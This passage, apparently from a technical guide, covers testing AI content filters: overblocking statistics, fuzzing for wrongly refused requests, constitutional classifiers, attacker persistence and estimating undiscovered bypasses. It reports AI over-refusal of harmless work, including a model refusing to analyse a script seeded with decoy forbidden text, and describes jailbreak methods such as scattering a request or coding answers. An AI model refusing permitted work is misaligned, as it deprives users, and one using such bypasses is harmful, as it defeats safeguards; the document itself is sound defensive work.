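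Whether 99 wrong stops for one right one is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does. It would be absurd on the drawing site but may be reasonable for weapons, and Anthropic made roughly that choice with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. A learned filter sent those queries to a less capable model. This also affected ordinary users. With the safeguards active, Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93 to 56 percent, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. In Axios's *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between models said that customers wanted to rely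 less on Claude, partly because of such interventions.

Anthropic then revised the filter to block less. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the rules that define forbidden content, described the harmless uses in detail, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the filter. In the company's tests, this cut the number of diverted biology queries by about 85 percent. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that version 5.2 blocked 55 percent fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests, with safeguards that Anthropic considers equally strong. Because these figures are all reductions, a user can't tell from them how many harmless requests the filters still stop.

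### Fuzzing for harmless requests

Fuzzing can also search for overblocking if the tester reverses the oracle:

overblock(*x*) = 1 if block(*x*) = 1 and *x* is harmless, and 0 otherwise.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ORFUZZ*, built such a fuzzer for language models that refuse harmless requests. It starts from more than 300 seeds per model, sorted into eight topics such as crime and mental health. To pick a seed, it uses a score that adds the average reward so far to a bonus for seeds it has rarely tried:

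score = *r*/*n* + √(2 ln *t* / *n*).

Here *r* is the total reward a seed has earned, *n* is the number of times the fuzzer has used it, and *t* is the total number of selections. The fuzzer applies the same formula to its mutations. Some mutations shorten, expand or rephrase the request, some insert or substitute alarming words (turning "end the python process" into "kill the python process"), and some change the setting or the task. A language model also rewrites the instructions for each mutation based on what has worked.

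Judging what is harmful is again the hard part. Zhang and colleagues had 20 volunteers rate 2,500 pairs of requests and answers, then trained a model to reproduce their ratings. The volunteers rated about half of the supposedly harmless prompts in an existing test set as harmful. They also rated prompts that put a harmful phrase inside a harmless task, such as counting the words in a sentence about bombs. Llama 3.1 wrongly refused 87 percent of these. A blocklist that bans "cat" makes the same mistake when it blocks "Draw any animal except a cat".

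The fuzzer generated 450 requests for each of five small open models. On average, 6.98 percent were harmless requests that the model refused, ranging from 1.3 percent for Phi-3.5 to 16 percent for Llama 3.1. Three simpler methods averaged between 0.4 and 1.9 percent. When the researchers switched off the rewriting of mutation instructions, the fuzzer's rate fell by more than half, to 3.16 percent. The same judge guided the search and scored the outcome, so the search may have favored requests that the judge wrongly labels harmless.

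Zhang and colleagues also published 1,855 of the generated requests as a test set. Ten models refused these requests 63.56 percent of the time on average. However, the researchers had kept only requests that at least three of the original five models refused, and those five were among the ten, so the figure doesn't mean that models refuse most harmless requests.

Testing a blocklist for overblocking is easier than testing a model. The owner can run each new pattern over a large sample of acceptable past requests and read the ones it would have blocked. If a pattern matches the letters *cat* anywhere, this test would immediately turn up requests that mention caterpillars, catfish and vacations.

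### Text planted to trigger filters

Some people exploit overblocking. In October 2026, *Why Is This Fingerprinting Script Creating Bioweapons?* by veritas described a script found while crawling 10,000 websites for browser fingerprinting, which recognizes a visitor's browser from small differences in how it draws graphics. Some of the script's functions had names about calculating lethal doses of poison. The script also contained invisible characters that decoded to fake instructions, which asked for help with weapons and other forbidden subjects and mentioned the Tiananmen Square protests.

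The author concluded that all this was meant to make AI tools refuse to analyze the script. OpenAI's model Astra did refuse, even after veritas explained that the names were probably misleading. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 complied with the same prompt. This evidence comes from one script and a handful of attempts, but Markovic (2026) had reported a similar case two months earlier in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, where a malicious script contained a fake request about nuclear weapons.

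Overblocking in a tool that analyzes suspicious files is a security hole as well as a nuisance, because an attacker can stop the analysis by adding a few words to a file. A keyword list in front of the tool would make this easier. But lists can also be part of the solution. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) notes that pattern searches such as YARA rules, which malware analysts use to recognize known code, still work on spyware containing such text. A YARA match marks the file for attention, whereas a match in a safety filter ends the analysis. A blocklist can work more like YARA if its owner sends matches to a person or a better filter instead of refusing outright.

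### Constitutional classifiers

Learned filters are the main alternative to longer lists, and Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on the drawbacks of its own, called constitutional classifiers. A language model writes the training examples for these filters from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what users may and may not ask for. Developers update the filter by changing the rules and retraining it, instead of adding entries to a list.

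The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations, an increase that Anthropic's post about the work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, says was not statistically significant. In automated tests, jailbreaks succeeded 86 percent of the time without the filters and 4.4 percent with them.

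Later testing found that attackers could get past separate input and output filters by scattering a forbidden request through a longer text for the model to reassemble, or by having the model answer in code words that looked harmless to a filter that checked only the answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced both filters with one that checks the answer together with the request. On the drawing site, such a filter could stop "Draw a button asleep on a sofa" if it also checked the earlier message defining *button*.

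Reading both sides cost 50 percent more than the older design, so the researchers put a cheap filter in front of it. If *c*₁ is the cost of the first filter, *c*₂ the cost of the second, and *e* the share of traffic that the first passes on, the average cost per exchange is

*c* = *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂.

In the first attempt, the first-stage filter used a third as much compute as the second-stage filter and passed on 10 percent of traffic. The total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second-stage filter on everything, and most of it went to the first stage. A linear probe then replaced the first-stage filter. The probe is a simple formula applied to numbers that the guarded model has already computed while writing its answer, so it takes almost no extra compute. It passes on about 5.5 percent of traffic, which reduces *c* from 0.43 to about 0.055, an eighth of its earlier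 value.

| Design | Cost relative to older design | Serious vulnerabilities found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then expensive filter | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and filter together | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

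A serious vulnerability in this testing is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. In about 1,700 hours of testing, no attack on the final system got such answers to all eight. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1 percent to the computation needed to run the model.

The savings are clear, but the improvement in security is less certain. If the final system were as weak as the first one in the table, 198,000 attempts would reveal 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 12 percent. Skilled testers outside the bounty program, using automated tools and a lot of effort, also found attacks on the third design that worked on every question. Anthropic describes the final refusal rate as an 87 percent drop, but that is relative to the 0.38 percent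 from 2025. The drop from the 0.073 percent in the table is just under a third.

Even a filter that blocks only 0.05 percent of messages blocks many permitted ones when violations are rare. If 100 messages in a million are forbidden and the filter blocks 500, at least 400 of the blocked messages were permitted.

### Other ways to limit the damage

Checking finished pictures for cats would work whether the request came as a riddle, in Welsh or in a private code, but the drawing site would pay to make pictures that it then threw away, and the child would wait longer for a refusal. The checking program would also make mistakes, perhaps with lynxes and some small dogs. Output checks are weaker for text, because a model can disguise an answer. However, disguising answers can make them less useful to the attacker. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, two attacks of this kind lowered Claude Opus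 4's score on difficult science questions from 74 percent to 49 and 32 percent.

The owner can also limit what the system can do. An image model trained without any pictures of cats couldn't draw one well, whatever the prompt, but removing every cat from millions of training pictures would be expensive and would probably make the model worse at drawing tigers. A cheaper option is to limit who gets which abilities. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, while organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for access to Mythos. This spares some legitimate users from overblocking, but it adds paperwork, and a wrongly approved applicant could do harm.

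Rate limits slow down an attacker's search, but they help little when bypasses are common. Against the 10,000-entry list in the Zipf example, an attacker needs about three attempts on average, and no usable site can limit people to two. If only one attempt in 2,000 succeeds, a limit of 20 requests a day stretches the average search to 100 days for an attacker with a single account. Rate limits therefore work best in front of a filter that is already hard to get past. They also restrict children who use the site heavily and the owner's fuzzer, which needs an exemption.

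### Why failure rates don't simply multiply

Multiplying the failure rates of several filters gives the share of forbidden requests that get past all of them only if the filters fail independently. If a list misses 28 percent of forbidden requests and a learned filter misses 14 percent, then 3.9 percent get past both, provided that requests that get past the list are no more likely than others to get past the learned filter. Usually they are more likely to, because some requests are hard for every filter to catch, so the actual share is usually higher than 3.9 percent.

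Suppose 80 percent of forbidden requests are plain and 20 percent are descriptions. The numbers are invented:

| | Plain requests | Descriptions | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| List misses | 10% | 100% | 28% |
| Learned filter misses | 5% | 50% | 14% |
| Both miss | 0.5% | 50% | 10.4% |

The true figure is 10.4 percent, more than two and a half times the product. An attacker who sends only descriptions gets through half the time, and for that attacker the list adds no protection at all. The correct formula is

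P(both miss) = P(list misses) × P(learned filter misses, given that the list missed).

In the example, the last term is 37 percent instead of 14 percent. An owner can measure that term by sending the list's confirmed bypasses to the learned filter.

Filters that use different kinds of evidence are less likely to fail together. Cunningham and colleagues compared how two language-model filters and a probe, which reads the guarded model's internal numbers, scored attempted jailbreaks. The two language-model filters' scores agreed more closely with each other than the probe's did with the larger filter's. Combining the probe with the larger filter stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone, while combining the two language-model filters helped only modestly. All of them had learned from similar training data, so the benefit probably came from the probe's access to the model's internal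 numbers.

False positives also add up across layers. If two filters each block a different 0.5 percent of harmless messages, and either can refuse a message on its own, the site refuses 1 percent of them.

### Keeping the list as one layer

A list is still worth keeping behind or beside better filters. In the Zipf example, 1,000 entries handle half of ordinary requests with almost no computation. A list is also useful while a learned filter is out of date. Anthropic's repair of its biology filter took weeks, but a list's owner needs only minutes to block a phrasing that is spreading online. The owner can remove the entry once the retrained filter stops the phrasing by itself.

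The list's value depends heavily on how the owner connects it to the other filters. If the list can only pass suspicious messages to a learned filter, as the probe does in Anthropic's system, its overblocking does little harm. In the earlier example, the learned filter would check 5,050 messages instead of a million and could release most of the 5,000 harmless ones. But every phrasing that gets past the list would also skip the learned filter and reach the image model unchecked. It is safer to run the learned filter on everything and let the list refuse by itself only where its patterns almost never match harmless text. `\bkittens?\b` could qualify on the drawing site. A match on *lands on its feet* shouldn't trigger a refusal by itself, but it could still justify an extra check of the finished picture.

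## Estimating what a test run has missed

A fuzzing run produces a list of bypasses, but it doesn't show how many others exist. Ecologists have the same problem when they collect insects in a rain forest. They never catch every species, so they have spent decades working out what they can infer from a catch about the species they missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to fuzzing, treating each test as a captured insect and the behavior it reveals as the insect's species.

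For a blocklist, a species is a kind of bypass, meaning all the phrasings that get through the same gap in the list. The basic method needs every test to belong to exactly one species, so blocked variants form one species and harmless variants that the list rightly let through form another.

### The chance of finding a new kind

A kind that turned up 500 times reveals almost nothing about what is missing. Kinds that turned up only once are more informative, because the run could easily have missed them. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, uses only these kinds:

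*U* = *f*₁ / *n*.

Here *n* is the number of tests, *f*₁ is the number of kinds of bypass seen exactly once, and *U* is the discovery probability, the chance that the next test finds a new kind. Suppose a run of 2,000 tests on the drawing site finds 40 kinds, 12 of them exactly once. Then *U* = 12 / 2,000 = 0.6 percent, so finding the next new kind should take about 167 more tests.

Shuffling the 2,000 tests shows why this works. The last test in the shuffled order reveals a new kind only if no other test revealed the same kind, which is true of exactly 12 tests. The chance that the last test reveals a new kind is therefore 12 in 2,000. The chance for the next test should be about the same, or very slightly lower because the fuzzer will have already run one more test.

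The discovery probability is usually much lower than the bypass rate. If 300 of the 2,000 tests got past the list, the bypass rate is 15 percent, but most of those bypasses repeat a kind the run had already found. If the owner closes all 40 gaps without opening new ones, new tests from the same fuzzer should get past the list about 0.6 percent of the time.

An estimate based on 12 kinds is rough. If six other kinds turned up exactly twice (*f*₂ = 6), the typical error is about 0.24 percentage points, using the standard approximation √(*f*₁ + 2*f*₂) / *n*, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.1 percent.

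Many testers look at how long ago the fuzzer last found something, which is far less reliable than counting what it has found only once. Böhme ran AFL on an image library and counted each path through the program as a species. After 12 hours, 447 paths had turned up exactly once in 63.6 million tests, so finding a new path was expected to take about 142,000 more tests. After 24 hours, 95 paths had turned up exactly once in 124.8 million tests, and the expected wait had risen to 1.3 million tests. An estimate based on the time since the last discovery sometimes changed by a factor of more than 10,000 within seconds.

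### How many kinds there are

The owner may also want to know how many kinds exist in total. Ecologists often use an estimate named Chao1, after the statistician Anne Chao:

estimated total = kinds found + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂).

For the drawing site, this is 40 + 12² / (2 × 6) = 52, so the run missed an estimated 12 kinds. If no kind turned up exactly twice, *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1) / 2 replaces the last term.

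The formula is exact, on average, if all the rare kinds are equally rare. Suppose each turns up once per 2,000 tests on average. A run of 2,000 tests will then miss about 37 percent of them, find 37 percent once and 18 percent twice. For every six kinds seen twice, there should be 12 seen once and 12 missed, as in the example.

If some kinds are much rarer than others, the true total is higher than the estimate. Suppose the site also has 1,000 kinds that each turn up once in two billion tests. A run of 2,000 tests would almost certainly find none of them, so *f*₁ and *f*₂ wouldn't change and the estimate would still be 52, even though the true total was 1,052. Chao1 is therefore a lower bound, and no formula could do much better, because the run contains no information about kinds that rare.

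In Böhme's experiments on libxml2, a program that reads structured text files, the estimate after six hours implied a total of about 8,900 paths. AFL found an average of 10,846 in 800 hours. The estimate is a lower bound only on average, so the estimate from a single run can be too high. On the image library, the formula gave 6,371 paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24. After a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and the estimate was 5,408.

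### What a longer run would find

For an owner who can run only another 2,000 tests, the total number of kinds matters less than how many new ones those tests will find. In *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, Eriksson (2026) distinguishes how much one could discover from how much one will discover in a given time. The second question goes back to the naturalist Alexander Corbet, who spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would find on a return trip.

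For a short return trip, the standard answer is the Good–Toulmin formula. If the new run is *r* times as long as the old one, and *f*₃ is the number of kinds seen three times, then

expected new kinds = *r* · *f*₁ − *r*² · *f*₂ + *r*³ · *f*₃ − …

Suppose *f*₃ = 3. For 1,000 more tests, *r* = 0.5 and the first terms are 6 − 1.5 + 0.4, so the owner should expect about five new kinds. For 20,000 more tests, *r* = 10 and the first terms are 120, −600 and 3,000, so the formula gives no useful estimate. Eriksson proves that the formula is close to the best possible for new runs up to about as long as the old one, and solves the open problem of how to put a margin of error on it. For somewhat longer runs, Eriksson gives a new estimator with better guarantees.

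Predictions far beyond that need an assumption about how the discoveries continue. Eriksson uses a power law, the same kind of curve as Heaps' law, with a simple estimate of its exponent: the share of the kinds found so far that turned up only once. In the example this is 12 / 40 = 0.3, and 18,000 more tests should reveal

40 × (10^0.3 − 1) ≈ 40 new kinds.

If the rare kinds were all equally rare, as in the explanation of Chao1, the same 18,000 tests would reveal only about 12. The first 2,000 tests fit both predictions, so only more testing can show which prediction is closer.

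### When a run finds nothing

If a run finds no bypasses at all, no kind of bypass has turned up once, and the Good–Turing estimate is zero. That is too optimistic, especially after a short run. A better question is how high the bypass rate *p* could be without making such a clean run surprising. If the tests are independent, the chance of no bypasses in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This is 5 percent when

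*p* ≈ 3 / *n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean tests, the 95 percent upper limit is 1 percent, and after 2,000 it is 0.15 percent. If 100,000 requests reached the site with wordings like the fuzzer's, up to 150 of them could still get through.

For runs without failures, Böhme instead counts kinds of ordinary behavior, such as program paths. An undiscovered failure would also be a new kind, so *f*₁ / *n* also puts an upper limit on the chance of a failure. But this limit is lower than 3 / *n* only if fewer than three kinds turned up exactly once, so the simpler rule usually gives the lower limit.

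*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how strongly a clean run supports one failure rate over another. A run of 520 tests with no failures is about 14 times more likely if the true failure rate is 0.5 percent than if it is 1 percent, but only 1.3 times more likely if the rate is 0.05 percent than if it is 0.1 percent. The same clean run is therefore good evidence that common failures are absent but almost no evidence about rare ones.

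A clean run is also weak evidence if the fuzzer is weak. Kaur compares testing procedures by how differently they perform on safe and unsafe systems. If a procedure succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of safe ones, a single failed attempt multiplies the odds that the system is safe by nine. If it succeeds against 90 percent of both, a failed attempt is no evidence. The drawing site's owner can check the fuzzer by removing the *kitten* pattern from a copy of the list. A fuzzer that doesn't find this gap wouldn't find similar ones in the real list.

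The 3 / *n* rule assumes that the tests are independent, but variants of the same seed are not. Suppose the 2,000 tests are 100 variants each of 20 seeds, and results for the same seed agree fairly closely (*ρ* = 0.5 in the formula for effective sample size). The run then provides about as much information as 40 independent tests, and the upper limit rises from 0.15 percent to about 7.5 percent.

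### What the estimates leave out

All these figures describe only the phrasings that this fuzzer would produce with the same seeds and mutations. Böhme compares this limit to a net that doesn't catch species smaller than its mesh. A fuzzer that only swaps words for their synonyms may run until *f*₁ reaches zero without producing a riddle or a sentence in Welsh, and the blocklist might let all of these through.

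*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) suggests sampling from users instead. The formula is still *f*₁ / *n*, but *f*₁ is now the number of defects that exactly one person in the sample encountered, and the result is the chance that the next user encounters a defect nobody has seen. The drawing site's owner could have someone check 2,000 randomly chosen past requests and the pictures they produced. This would reveal more about ordinary children than a fuzzer could, but little about people trying to get past the list.

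The method needs a count of how many users encountered each defect. A list of reported bugs isn't enough, because people tend to file each bug once no matter how many users encounter it, so common defects look rare. The sample also has to include users who encountered no defect, or the result will be a share of reports instead of a share of users.

The "upper bound" in the paper's title holds only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and a sample of 25, the estimate averaged 29.3 percent and the true figure averaged 27.7 percent, but the estimate was at least as high as the true figure in only 53 percent of samples. An owner who needs a safe limit has to add a margin of error.

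Repairs can also change what users type. While *kitten* gets past the filter, a child who wants a cat has no reason to try anything else. Once the owner blocks *kitten*, some children will try other words, and the old sample contains little evidence about which ones.

#### Feedback during the run

The estimates assume that the chance of producing each kind stays the same throughout the run. A guided fuzzer changes these chances by design. If it adds "Draw a kitten on a couch" to its pool, it becomes more likely to produce similar phrasings, including kinds it could hardly have reached before. In Böhme's run on the image library, the number of paths seemed to be leveling off at about 3,000 shortly before the six-hour mark, then rose suddenly. Anyone estimating the total just before the jump would have thought the search was nearly complete.

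Böhme found that this error shrinks in long runs, as discoveries become rare and the pool stops changing. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) developed estimators that account for feedback, but according to Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, feedback still prevents accurate estimates of how much of a program a fuzzer can reach. Blind runs on a blocklist take little compute, so its owner can avoid the problem by doing a separate one for the estimate, with fixed seeds and a fixed chance of each mutation.

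Discarding repeats also distorts the estimate. If the fuzzer stops producing *kitten* phrasings after the first one gets through, and does the same for every other kind, all 40 kinds will turn up exactly once and the estimate will be 2 percent instead of 0.6 percent.

#### What counts as a kind

The estimate can change greatly with the tester's definition of a kind. Suppose the 300 bypasses in the example are all worded differently. If each wording counts as a separate kind, *f*₁ is 300 and *U* is 15 percent, the same as the bypass rate. If the tester uses only three broad kinds (other words for cats, descriptions and other languages), each will probably turn up many times, and *U* will be zero. For an owner who plans to repair the list, the most useful definition of a kind is probably all the phrasings that one new entry would stop. Many descriptions will then be separate kinds, so *f*₁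 may stay high however long the run lasts, which is realistic because the set of possible phrasings is open-ended.

Sorting mistakes matter most for the rarest kinds. Böhme cites a study in which experts were right only 60 percent of the time about whether two photographs showed the same species of bumblebee. If four of the 12 kinds seen once turn out to be harmless requests, *U* falls from 0.6 to 0.4 percent, and the estimated total falls from 52 to about 41. A person should therefore read every bypass that is the only one of its kind, which takes a few minutes for 12.

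The opposite mistake is harder to notice. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, points out that statistical guarantees cover only the failures that the oracle can recognize. If the oracle that judges whether each phrasing asks for a cat doesn't know Welsh, it will count Welsh requests as harmless, and the estimate will leave them out.

Some phrasings also reveal several gaps in one test. "Draw a moggy with two kittens" gets through only if the list lacks both "moggy" and "kittens". Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, show that this can badly distort the Good–Turing estimate in ordinary software. In their illustration, the hundredth test reaches a new part of the program and raises the number of code sections seen only once from 4 to 1,021. The estimate becomes 1,021 / 100 = 10.21, which can't be a probability. They instead count the tests that reach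 at least one such section, which gives three tests and an estimate of 3 percent. On eight real programs, this cut the median error to a fifth. The Good–Turing error should be smaller for a blocklist, because a short request rarely uses more than two gaps.

### Repeated attempts

A low bypass rate may not protect a site from someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has a chance *p* = 5 percent of success, the chance of at least one success in *N* = 100 independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, or 99.4 percent. The actual chance is lower if 5 percent is an average over requests that differ in difficulty.

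Statisticians often describe such differences with a Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Two numbers, *α* and *β*, set its shape, and its mean is *α* / (*α* + *β*). The average chance of at least one success is then

1 − B(*α*, *β* + *N*) / B(*α*, *β*),

where B is the Beta function, which most statistical software includes. With *α* = 0.2 and *β* = 3.8, the mean is again 5 percent. About a third of requests have a success rate below 0.1 percent, and about 8 percent have one above 20 percent.

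| Attempts per request | Same 5% chance for every request | Chances vary, average 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 24% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 49% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 68% |

The last column rises slowly because each failure makes it more likely that the request is hard. The first attempt succeeds 5 percent of the time, but among requests that have failed 99 times, the next attempt succeeds only about 0.2 percent of the time.

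*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this model to predict the results of long attacks from short ones. Once *N* is large, the share of requests that have never succeeded shrinks in proportion to *N*^(−*α*). In the example, about 51 percent of requests are still unsuccessful after 100 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, that share is multiplied by 10^(−0.2) ≈ 0.63, which leaves 32 percent. In tests on language models, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

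Feng and colleagues also found that one attack method did worse than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. Comparing fuzzers or filters on single attempts can therefore rank them in the wrong order for an attacker who keeps trying. The fitted values of *α* and *β* apply only to the requests, attack and system that produced them.

The Beta distribution doesn't always fit. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports an experiment in which some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt, while many others never succeeded in 100 attempts. The researchers had to add a separate group to the model for requests with no chance of success. This changes predictions over many attempts, because a Beta curve eventually reaches 100 percent, while a curve with such a group levels off below it. However, 100 failures aren't enough to tell whether a request is impossible or has a success rate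 of one in 10,000.

### Forecasting rare failures

A developer may test a few thousand requests before release and then receive billions. The worst of these will probably be worse than anything in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for estimating how much worse.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can handle the same request safely many times and then fail. Jones and colleagues so measured each request's probability of causing a failure instead of recording the result of a single try. They found that with each tenfold increase in the number of requests, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks in magnitude by roughly the same factor.

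Suppose the worst request in 100 typically has a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³), and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 100 (10⁻²). The exponent goes from −3 to −2, so each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies it by two thirds. The worst request in 10,000 should then have a probability of 10^(−1.33), or 4.6 percent, and the worst in 100,000 a probability of 10^(−0.89), or 13 percent. The actual method fits a line through the ten highest probabilities in the test instead of using two points.

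To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated large sets of requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, made forecasts from small samples, and compared the forecasts with results from the remaining requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72 percent were. That margin is wide, since a forecast of 1 percent could mean a true value anywhere from 0.1 to 10 percent. But the method underestimated the risk only 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the requests.

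Many small risks can also add up. If request *i* fails with probability *p*ᵢ, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

If each of 90,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is about 59 percent, even though nobody could identify any particular request as dangerous.

A blocklist either always blocks or always allows a given text, so each phrasing's probability of getting through is 0 or 1, which leaves nothing to extrapolate. The drawing site's owner could instead measure the chance that a random rewording of each seed gets through, then use the results from 1,000 seeds to forecast the highest chance among 100,000. Nobody seems to have tested the method on blocklists this way. Jones and colleagues also assumed that later requests would resemble the test requests and that attackers wouldn't adapt. Their forecasts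 covered at most 1,000 times as many requests as the test, so forecasting from 1,000 requests to a billion would go far beyond the evidence.

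## When to test and how to divide the effort

How often to test a filter depends on how quickly somebody else can get past it. If attackers send *q* attempts a day between them, and each attempt gets through with probability *p*, the first bypass takes about

1 / (*pq*) days.

One person with a simple program can easily send 1,000 attempts a day. Against a word list, the chance *p* that an attempt gets through could be 0.44, based on a program that needed an average of 2.26 queries in 2023. The first bypass would then take about three minutes on average. Against a much stronger filter, with *p* = 0.00001, it would take 100 days.

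After that, the bypass works until the owner closes it. Suppose the owner repairs the filter every *T* days, each repair closes all the bypasses that attackers have found, and *p* stays the same because so many others remain. On average, attackers then have a working bypass for this share of the time:

1 − (1 − e^(−*pqT*)) / (*pqT*).

| Time between repairs | Word list, *p* = 0.44 | Stronger filter, *p* = 0.00001 |
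|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95% | 0.02% |
| 1 day | 99.8% | 0.5% |
| 1 week | over 99.9% | 3.4% |
| 30 days | over 99.9% | 14% |
| 1 year | over 99.9% | 73% |

No realistic repair schedule protects the word list. To keep the exposed time under 10 percent, the owner would have to repair the list every 42 seconds, and Microsoft's service takes about five minutes to activate a new term. The weekly keyword updates that China's standards recommend make no difference against such an attacker, though they may help with phrasings that spread among ordinary users. Halving *p* wouldn't help much either, since the first bypass would still take only six or seven minutes. The schedule matters a lot with the stronger filter, where moving from monthly to weekly repairs cuts the exposed time from 14 to 3.4 percent.

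The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the owner learns of every bypass by the next repair. It also uses a single *p*, but Jones and colleagues found that the probability of failure varies widely between requests. If half of all requests never get through and the rest succeed once in 50,000 attempts, the average is still 1 in 100,000. Attackers who will accept any success wait 100 days, but someone who wants one particular request to get through waits 50 days if it is in the second group and never succeeds if it is in the first.

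### Changes that call for a new test

A calendar alone isn't enough, because *p* can change overnight. In ordinary software, most new bugs arrive with new code. Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, cite an earlier finding that recent code changes had introduced 77 percent of fuzzing-related bugs. For a filter, five kinds of change matter:

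| Change | Example on the drawing site | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| The filter | The owner adds a pattern or updates the normalization program | Stored phrasings, both forbidden and harmless, against the list |
| The model behind it | The new image model can interpret Welsh | Phrasings that used to pass the list but produce no cat |
| The system's instructions | The owner shortens them and drops the line about cats | Known bypasses of the list, against the whole site |
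| The languages served | The site opens in Spanish | New Spanish phrasings, both forbidden and harmless |
| The paraphrasers available | A better language model becomes free to use | New variants from that model, against every layer |

The owner may not know about some of these changes, because companies that host models sometimes update them without changing the version number. Chishti (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, warns that such silent updates can weaken safety constraints. The paper suggests that customers write down what the model may and may not do, test each category of risk separately, and block any update that fails. In exploratory work on several model versions, Chishti found that targeted tests could reveal deterioration that didn't show up in overall scores. But a customer can't block an update that the host has already installed, so the drawing site also needs a small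 daily test, even when nothing seems to have changed.

A better paraphraser is the easiest change to overlook because the site stays the same. It raises *p* only for attackers who use it, so tests with last year's paraphraser can still give reassuring results.

### Regression sets

A regression set is a stored collection of past failures that the owner runs again after every change. *Draw a kitten on a couch* goes into the drawing site's set as soon as somebody confirms that it got through. If a later edit accidentally deletes the *kitten* pattern, the next run will reveal it. The set should also contain harmless requests that the filter once blocked, such as one for a caterpillar, because a repair can cause the filter to block them again.

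*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping the test set frozen and compact, with past failures and the most important everyday uses, and running it automatically whenever the model, the prompt templates or the documents behind the system change. The developer then compares the outputs with those of the previous version, using the same oracles, and accepts or reverses the change. The outputs don't have to be identical, since a model can word a refusal in many ways. With a blocklist, if nobody has changed the list or the program that applies it, every verdict must match the previous run, so any difference means that something has broken.

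*RADE* (2026) gives a measure for comparing two versions of a system. If *g*(*x*) is what the old version does with request *x*, and *g*′(*x*) is what the new version does, the drift is

*D* = P(*g*(*x*) ≠ *g*′(*x*)).

A drop in the number of bypasses can hide new ones. For example, an update might change 60 verdicts in a set of 2,000 requests for cats, so *D* is 3 percent. If it blocks 45 phrasings that used to pass but passes 15 that used to be blocked, the bypass count falls by 30, and the owner has to look at the individual changes to find the 15 new gaps. The measure also misses changes within an outcome. If the site drew a cot last month and draws a cat today, both count as "drew a picture", so *RADE* recommends scoring the content separately.

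*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) still lists safety regression testing as an open problem. Chishti also leaves open how to set reliable thresholds for a model that answers differently each time. Neither problem is serious for a blocklist, but an owner who tests the whole site should send each phrasing several times before concluding that an update made the site less safe.

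### Paraphrasers held in reserve

Fresh variants are a better test of a repaired filter than the regression set, but only slightly better if they come from the paraphraser used for the repair, because they tend to contain the words the owner has just added to the list. The owner should therefore keep at least one paraphraser out of the repair work and use it only to test the repaired filter.

Suppose the drawing site uses three paraphrasers to find gaps and holds back a fourth. The numbers are invented:

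| | Bypass rate before repair | Bypass rate after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Three paraphrasers used for repair | 60% | 12% |
| Paraphraser held back | 58% | 41% |

The repair cut the bypass rate by only 17 percentage points for phrasings the repair team hadn't seen. The owner would think it had cut the rate by 48 points if they judged by the first row.

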